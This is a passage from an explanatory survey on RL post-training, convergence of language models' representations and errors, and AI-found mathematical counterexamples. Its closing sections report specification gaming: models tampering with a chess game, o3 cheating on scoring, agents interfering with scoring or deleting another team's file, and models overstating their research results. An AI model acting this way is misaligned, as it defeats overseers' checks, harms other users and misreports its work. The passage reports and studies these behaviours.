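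The relation also doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain. Cui and colleagues could hold entropy steady by adding a simple reward for it, but performance didn't improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites another team that improved performance by deliberately minimizing entropy. H describes single tokens, not whole solutions. The test scores measured accuracy rather than pass@k, so the higher-entropy models may have become more reliable without solving a wider range of problems.

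### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, compares answers from a base model with 4 billion parameters and its RLVR-trained version on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. In 16 answers to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 distinct openings (the first 300 characters), and the trained model produced 3.2. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem".

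But the average number of distinct final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0, so counting openings would exaggerate how far the trained model had converged on single answers. The base model's extra answers were not all useful, because it was right in only 10% of its attempts, compared with 19% for the trained model.

Removing all variety from a model's first word can increase the number of problems it solves. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with "Alright" and let it generate the rest freely, pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 13.2% and pass@16 from 30% to 35%.

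They also tested whether the gain comes only from concentrating on answers that were already likely under the base model. They sampled answers with probability proportional to the fourth power of the base model's probability, which raises optimization pressure without training. On an easier mathematics test, this recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training for three pairs of models. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. Training had changed which choices were most likely, as well as how much more likely they were than the alternatives.

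To find those choices, Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid that compares the base model's most likely next token with the trained model's at every step. If the two match, the hybrid samples from the base model. If they differ, which happens about 4% of the time, it uses the trained model's token.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
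| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model matched the trained one only at 256 attempts. The hybrid beat both, though its 5.9-point lead over the base model was not quite statistically significant. The order at 256 attempts was the same for 8-billion-parameter models, with the hybrid at 72.5%, the base model at 68.3% and the trained model at 66.8%.

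Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer didn't work nearly as well. A mixture with almost the same pass@1 as the hybrid reached only 61.5% at 256 attempts. The hybrid avoided most of the trade-off that Liu describes, possibly because it combines choices from two models within a single solution. In Liu's theory, a model can only change how often it uses each complete strategy.

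The hybrid also keeps much of the benefit of training while producing more variety, with 9.7 distinct openings per problem. However, it runs both models at every token, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal amounts of computing. Zhang and colleagues use it to study the effects of training and don't propose it as a practical system.

### Training for more than one attempt

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (November 2026), by Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, partly replicates the crossover on newer problems. It uses two models older than the AIME 2026 problems, so neither can have seen them in training. On those problems, ordinary reinforcement learning helped most with a single attempt, and its advantage shrank with more attempts. On hard coding problems, scored by the best share of tests passed in k attempts, the starting model caught up given enough attempts.

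The study's remedy is to train for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its slope is k(1 − p)^(k − 1), so once a model solves a problem reliably, a further gain in p adds almost nothing to pass@k. With k = 4, the slope is 3.9 at a success rate of 1% and 0.004 at 90%. Matrenok and colleagues show that multiplying each problem's rewards by this slope, calculated at the success rate the model should end up with, turns ordinary training into training for pass@k.

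With a KL penalty of 0.5, their equations give these ideal results:

| Success rate before training | After training for one attempt | After training for four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% |

Training for four attempts puts almost no weight on the easy problem and concentrates on the hardest one. In the experiments, this usually produced a smaller gain at one attempt but better results with many attempts. An earlier method called PKPO also trains for pass@k, but it needs at least k new answers to each problem at every step. The new approach can work with one new answer per problem, after a preparatory stage that adds at most 5% to training time.

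The multiplier protects variety by changing the model less on problems it already solves. It is the same for every correct answer to a problem, so it doesn't favour a rare correct method over a common one. Other methods reward variety directly, for example with a bonus for unusual final answers or for differences between whole solutions. According to Matrenok and colleagues, researchers have tested these methods in such different settings that none has become established.

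A model can also learn variety by imitating successful searches. *ENVS* (2026) studies agents that operate software through its graphical interface. An agent trained on actions from verified searches took more varied actions than its base model, while one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning took less varied ones.

### What failure in k attempts proves

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its success rate were 1.2%, it would fail all 256 attempts about 5% of the time. With about 95% confidence, 1,024 failures rule out only success rates above about 0.3%. If Model B in the worked example could solve its four hardest problems 1% of the time, its pass@50 would be 0.76 instead of 0.60, and it would solve nearly every problem within 500 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore can't show that training has removed a solution completely, nor can ProRL show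 that a base model would never have found one.

Lucky guesses can also make a model seem able to solve more problems than it can. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Models that spread their guesses widely benefit most from this, which could favour the base model.

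Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a test of school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it got right, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole crossover, especially since the crossover also appears in code, where a program can hardly pass all its tests by luck. But the AIME samples are too small to show whether guesses move the point where the curves cross.

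The number of attempts that matters also depends on whether someone can recognize a correct answer. A higher pass@256 is useful to a person with a reliable checker, who can generate hundreds of answers and keep one that works, but a person without a checker may have no way to choose among them.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. One chapter of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", but the book describes training runs on one or a few graphics processors. Frontier models have had far more training and have produced new mathematical proofs, but those successes don't show what their base models could have found in enough attempts. A direct test would compare a frontier model with its own base model at large k, using problems whose solutions a program can check in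 full.

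## Agreement between different models and between runs of one model

If strong optimizers converge, different companies' models should become more alike as they improve. Researchers have looked for this trend inside neural networks, in models' answers and in their stated preferences.

### Do networks represent the world in the same way?

A neural network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, with text and images as two shadows of the same world.

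"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models to develop more similar representations as they become more capable. Each new task a model has to perform rules out some representations, so few work for many tasks. A larger network can get closer to the best representation, if there is a single best one. Large networks also tend to find simple solutions, and there are fewer of those.

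Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten other captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. The score was the fraction of the ten that matched, so a perfect match would score 1 and two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16. The evidence was stronger within one medium. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly.

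Several teams have since tested the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger networks can look alike by accident. Larger networks often represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even when the data are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured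 by shared nearest neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that some large-scale structure survives the correction too. For each network, the researchers linked all 1,024 items into the tree with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. Larger models generally shared more links. But when links also had to have similar lengths, so that a 10% difference cut a link's weight to about 0.39, only 35% of the similarity remained. Some drop is automatic under a stricter rule, but the trend with model size also flattened, which matters more. Networks seem to agree increasingly on which things are related, but much less on how closely.

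A more damaging objection is that 1,024 items are too few. In a small collection, two models may match a picture of a car to the same neighbour because it is the only other car, whereas in a large one the vision model may pick a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the score between text and image models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall isn't inevitable. Text and image models still agreed on broad categories.

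Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did not continue the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and that their similarity to vision models levelled off. Language models are still very similar to one another. Within a single category of image, six of them ordered the captions by similarity in almost the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across families. These correlations don't show whether capability caused the agreement.

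### Why accuracy alone produces agreement

Similar representations don't guarantee similar answers, so researchers have also compared answers directly. These comparisons are hard to interpret because accurate models agree simply by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right 81% of the time, compared with 25% for two that are each 50% accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

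κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For questions with m options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

The last term covers cases where both models happen to choose the same wrong option. With four options, the expected agreement is 81% for the accurate pair and 33% for the other. If the accurate pair agrees 87% of the time and the other pair 53%, both pairs have a κ of 0.3, so they are equally similar beyond what accuracy explains. The full measure uses the probabilities each model assigns to all the options. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%. Comparing only their top choices would count this as complete disagreement, but the full measure counts it as about the agreement expected by chance.

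Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two large sets of questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On both sets, κ rose strongly with accuracy.

### Shared mistakes

A simpler approach looks only at questions that both models get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Among the 349 models on Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

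They also fitted a regression to find what predicts this agreement. The table shows the agreement it predicts for two models from different companies, with the other recorded features held constant. "Weaker" and "stronger" mean that both models' accuracy is one standard deviation below or above the average.

| Leaderboard | Random wrong answers | Two weaker models | Two average models | Two stronger models |
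|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 33% | 52% | 60% | 74% |
| Hugging Face | 13% | 39% | 40% | 45% |

Coming from the same company added only 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing an architecture added 8 on Hugging Face.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Frontier models were more accurate than open models, but their errors were more strongly correlated. The error correlation between frontier models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini.

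One exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), in which the two best models on 62 tasks, Claude and Gemini, had almost uncorrelated errors (0.12), while the errors of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90.

Shared mistakes limit how much a group of models can improve on a single one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

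Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different language models to rank résumés, about 20% got no interview. Some of these people may have been poor candidates, so some of the agreement between models may have been correct.

### What counts as agreeing too much

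Models can also share mistakes without being similar. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Both are 50% accurate overall, so a calculation that ignores difficulty would predict that they are right or wrong together half the time. The actual figure is 82%, because both get most of the easy questions right and most of the hard ones wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excess agreement depends on the choice of baseline and on which models and questions the researcher includes.

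Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the study cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation doesn't come from similar thinking.

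Wrong answers also differ in how tempting they are. Suppose a question has one right option and three wrong ones. If two weak models guess and both miss, they will pick the same wrong option a third of the time. Two stronger models that can rule out two of the wrong options but still miss the question will always pick the same one, so their agreement is partly a product of skill. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate this effect from other causes. Multiple-choice tests can also add an artefact. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model.

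*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. To correct for tempting wrong answers, it used the other 36 models to estimate, for each pair, how strongly each question attracts a particular wrong answer. Some excess agreement remained, averaging roughly 0.09 to 0.17 across groups of pairs on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. These figures may underestimate convergence, because the baseline also subtracts any mistake that nearly all models make.

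### Similar answers to open-ended questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, reported that different models often give very similar answers even to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. In its main example, the answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this example and found that the answers didn't form two clusters. They also objected to using the similarity between answers to unrelated requests as the baseline, because two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. They attribute much, but not all, of the reported similarity to the answers sharing a request, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably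 made answers more varied.

Comparing models with people avoids this problem, because both respond to the same request. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models chose the important sentences in a text and agreed with one another several times more than with human readers. These studies suggest that models are unusually alike, but they don't show that better models are more alike than worse ones.

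The similarity of two models' answers to open-ended requests is also a poor predictor of shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou measured how close the 38 models' answers were in meaning on 100 requests like those in *Artificial Hivemind*. Each pair's average similarity ranged from 0.61 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction in a numerical map of meaning. The excess of shared mistakes was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart.

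A measure based on file compression did better. A compression program can store two texts in less space together than separately if they share patterns. After Tieman and Markou adjusted for which characters each model used, the excess of shared mistakes was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Models can therefore express the same ideas and still fail on different questions.

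### Do preferences converge?

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tested whether different models' stated preferences converge. It had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, then gave each outcome a score, called a utility, that best explained the model's choices. Larger models chose more consistently, and their utilities were more alike from model to model.

The greater consistency could itself make models' preferences look more similar. Suppose two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.8. If half the variation in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.4. If only a tenth is noise, it will be 0.72, even though the underlying preferences are the same. Researchers can correct for this by testing each model twice and measuring how well its two sets of utilities match. A model's choices on a questionnaire may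 also differ from what it does when carrying out a task.

### Repeated runs of one model

A single model can fail in the same way every time, or differently on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to ask whether capable AI models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

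average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence".

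On every task and frontier model they measured, errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and they conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence.

Difficult tasks often take more steps, which may make failures on them less repeatable. If a model has a 1% chance of a random slip at each step, it will slip at least once in 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. Two runs will rarely slip at the same step.

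Incoherence is different from variety, though. The table applies the formula to a single question, scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Success rate | Average squared error | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99% |

With this scoring, incoherence equals the success rate. As the model improves, its results vary more at first and then less, while its incoherence keeps rising. A model that is right 99% of the time is very predictable, even though its rare failures are almost entirely random.

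When incoherence is measured over many questions, it also depends on how the model's successes are spread across them. A model that always solves the same half of the questions has an incoherence of zero. A model with a 50% chance of solving each question has an incoherence of 50%, and would solve nearly all of them at least once in ten attempts.

Random failures also limit how often different models make the same mistake, because a model that doesn't repeat its own mistakes can't consistently match another model's. Kim and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and single ratings, where errors can be highly repeatable, so strong models may not share as many mistakes on long tasks.

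### Skill, shared data and imitation

Accuracy predicts shared mistakes even between models from different companies, but this doesn't prove that skill causes them. More accurate models are usually newer, and newer models may share more training data. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several other likely causes of agreement, including overlapping web text, the same basic architecture, training to predict the next token, and similar fine-tuning.

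Some evidence suggests that the original training text contributes to the similarity of models' answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* found that fine-tuning examples could reveal or strengthen a tendency towards similar answers, but not create one. Prompting alone could also make base models' answers as uniform as those of fine-tuned models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated unfamiliar quantities and tended to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, which suggests a cause beyond one company's methods. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause.

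Skill and shared data can also jointly produce agreement. *Contextures* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that larger networks approach the same representation regardless of architecture. If that representation depends on the training data, larger models could converge when they learn from the same text but not when they learn from different text. To separate the two causes, researchers could train small and large models on non-overlapping collections of text. If the large models still agreed more than the small ones after correcting for accuracy, shared text could not fully explain the agreement.

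Architecture seems to matter less. Goel and colleagues suggest that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. They also found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which may be partly because those models were fine-tuned in similar ways.

Copying can produce much closer agreement than any of these causes. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Skill is unlikely to explain this much agreement on wrong answers, just as it was unlikely to explain why the chess engine Shredder most resembled older versions of Stockfish. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different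 developers, which reduces this problem, but a company can still train its model on the outputs of another company's model.

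## New solutions and unintended shortcuts found by AI systems, 2025 and 2026

Different language models make many of the same mistakes, but in 2026 they also found solutions that mathematicians had missed for decades. Two of these solutions were counterexamples to famous conjectures.

### More pairs of points at distance 1

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid does well if we choose the right distance and rescale the grid to make that distance 1. Before rescaling, a point deep inside a large grid has 4 neighbours at distance 1, 12 at distance 5 (because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4²) and 24 at distance √325. Larger grids offer distances with more neighbours, but the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed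 ε > 0, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) such pairs.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved this. Nine mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the proof and published a simpler version. The construction works roughly as follows:

1. Treat each grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, so that points can be multiplied as well as added.
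2. Replace these numbers with a richer number system, in which each number has f positions in the plane instead of one. In the systems used here, two numbers that are 1 apart in one position are 1 apart in all of them.
3. Keep the numbers whose f positions all lie inside a disc of fixed size.
4. Plot just one position of each number.
5. Repeat with a larger f.

The number of points, n, is at most B^f, and roughly A^f or more pairs are at distance 1, where A is larger than B and neither depends on f. The number of such pairs is therefore at least about n^(log A/log B). If A were 110 and B were 100, the exponent would be 1.02. In the nine mathematicians' example it is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since raised the exponent to 1.014, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance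 problem* (Senger, 2026). The best proven upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3.

In the comments that Alon and colleagues published with the proof, Thomas Bloom thinks people had mostly tried to prove Erdős right. Jacob Tsimerman did look for a counterexample, using number systems in which f stayed bounded. He also considered letting f grow, but that seemed too hard to control. Sawin explains that the idea also looked unpromising because taking larger and larger discs in any one fixed number system gives exactly Erdős's bound. Replacing the grid with another fixed system therefore brings no improvement, and this gave no reason to expect that letting f grow would.

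The new idea was to fix the disc and let f grow. Most of the tools were already in the literature. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model invented nothing fundamentally new. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if asked to look for one. If so, the solution was an option they could already reach but hadn't considered. Most of the model's recorded reasoning went into trying to build a counterexample.

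Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty as roughly 2^k + t, where k is the number of bits in a hint that would let an expert finish the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. An expert could try all 1,024 possible 10-bit hints, but not all of the roughly one trillion 40-bit hints. Gowers counts "Look for a counterexample" as more than one bit because it was so surprising. To someone who thought there was a 2% chance that Erdős was wrong, it would be worth 5.6 bits. Gowers guesses that the full hint for this disproof is fairly short.

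*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that later worked on the same problem without internet access and reached the central structure of OpenAI's solution. This is some evidence of convergence, but it comes from a single run, and the researchers chose the problem knowing that a counterexample existed.

### A map that can't be reversed

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) is reversible, because we can subtract the square of the second number from the first. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The map is reversible near any point where the determinant isn't zero. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero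 number everywhere, the whole map is reversible and its inverse also uses polynomials.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed this with a proof-checking program.

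Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote that a brute-force search looked highly unlikely to find such a map. For three polynomials of degree seven, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them must cancel. The polynomials have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total, 120 each. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

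Tao also gives a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three pairs of factors give the same cubic. But if the two factors have no root in common, a small change can't swap their roots, so the multiplication is reversible nearby. With two extra conditions, three ordinary coordinates can describe all the remaining pairs, which turns the multiplication into a map of the required kind. Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this last step.

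Before 2026, mathematicians had proved the conjecture for special cases, including all maps of degree two. For maps of two variables, where the conjecture is still open, computer-assisted work had ruled out counterexamples up to about degree 100. Some specialists had suspected that the conjecture was false for three or more variables. Unlike with Erdős's problem, they had considered that a counterexample might exist but hadn't found one.

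One of them, Arno van den Essen, had worked on the problem since 1985. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, shows how someone could have found the map with elementary algebra:

1. Make the third polynomial x + x²y + x³z, which factors into x(1 + xy + x²z). The polynomials in a reversible map never factor, so any map that includes this one and has a constant nonzero determinant is a counterexample.
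2. Assume that the other two polynomials contain z but no higher power of it.
3. Make the determinant's z² terms cancel, and then its z terms, choosing the simplest solution each time.
4. Solve for the few numbers that remain.

This gives Alpöge's map, apart from the scale of the variables. A search of this kind with ten choices and five plausible options for each would have about ten million combinations, which a computer could check. But van den Essen started from a polynomial that factors after seeing one in Alpöge's map. The reconstruction shows that a short route exists, but it doesn't show that people were close to finding it. We also don't know which route the model took.

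Other people found an infinite family of counterexamples the next day. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes counterexamples for every number of variables above two, including maps that send arbitrarily many points to the same place. In terms of the earlier menu example, the search added unlimited options that tie for best, since each one disproves the conjecture.

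### Known methods taken further

AI can also find new solutions by using an old method much more intensively. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinitely many solutions in fractions. The highest known rank rose from at least 28 in 2006 to at least 29 in 2024. It then reached 32 within a few months in 2026, mostly through searches that used AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

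Searchers have examined roughly 10¹⁹ elliptic curves and found thousands with rank at least 30 or 31, but only three with rank at least 32. All of the new curves come from a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular kind of surface. One searcher, Samuel Li, recently found several other suitable surfaces, but nobody seems to have a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks. So more computing power has produced many new curves, while the searchers have converged on one method.

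*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar case in programming. An AI system wrote a routine for graphics processors that was more than 15% better than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

It can be hard to tell whether two searches have converged independently, as recent work on the equations of fluid flow shows. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had spent 88 hours proving that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method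 after hearing about their unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. If the idea did pass between the two groups, the similarity is weaker evidence of what capable searchers find on their own.

### Inventing methods and choosing experiments

The model that found the Jacobian counterexample did badly at inventing an AI training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of invention.

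*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reported a similar result. Researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. One reason may be that feedback was harder to get. A computer can check a proposed Jacobian counterexample almost immediately, but testing a new training method requires expensive experiments whose results may be unclear.

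In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They compared it with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it needed about 43% as much computing for its experiments to make the same progress. Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

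Good move ordering in chess has a similar benefit. An agent that tries fewer poor experiments can follow good ones further, so considering fewer options can let it reach more of them. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency, not whether better models choose the same experiments. Their result is also compatible with Epoch AI's, because a model can choose well between experiments without being able to come up with an entirely new method.

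### Counting the failures

These discoveries show that AI systems can find remarkable solutions, but not how often they do. In Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem*, Bloom says AI is most useful when it can "explore a thousand dead ends" to find a connection that people missed. Companies have little reason to publish the dead ends. Daniel Litt notes in the comments on Erdős's problem that the best autonomous AI results have come from trying whole lists of problems. If a model had a 1% chance of solving each of 500 problems, it would solve about five, and a reader who heard only about those five would greatly overestimate how often it succeeds. Wood adds that the published proof leaves out all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof.

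Tests with a fixed set of problems avoid this bias. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level mathematics problems in the second batch of First Proof. The Epoch AI tests also count failures. These results matter for claims about what a capable model will usually find. The discoveries are still real, since one valid counterexample disproves a conjecture.

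Selection also affects the comparison with people, because the famous problems AI has solved so far may be those that happened to have a fairly short solution where few people had looked. Litt suggests that such problems exist because specialists settle on a poor approach or a false belief, or because the solution needs ideas from another field.

### Shortcuts that designers did not want

A more capable agent can also find more ways of scoring well without doing what its designers intended. Weak searchers can find such shortcuts too, as in the stories from simulated evolution, so the existence of specification gaming doesn't prove that capability increases it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early controlled test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on rewards that differed slightly from the real goal, and varied the agents' capability, for example by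 using larger networks or longer training. More capable agents often earned more reward but did worse on the real goal, and sometimes their behaviour changed abruptly as capability passed a threshold.

In one of these tests, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The real goal was short journeys, but the reward was average speed, and a more capable agent learned to stop cars from joining. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 100 km/h, and letting one more join would slow everyone to 80. If the extra car waits at the entrance, the average speed of all 21 cars is about 95 km/h, so the agent earns more reward by never letting it join.

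In 2025, Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess program. Some reasoning models often tampered with the game without further prompting, while older models such as GPT-4o did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work. The evaluator METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 0.7% of attempts on one set of tasks and about 30% on another. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the second set because o3 could see the whole scoring program.

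In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models on the same 25 scenarios. A run counts as cheating if, for example, the agent interferes with the scoring or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that one agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a file that another team was using.

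| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

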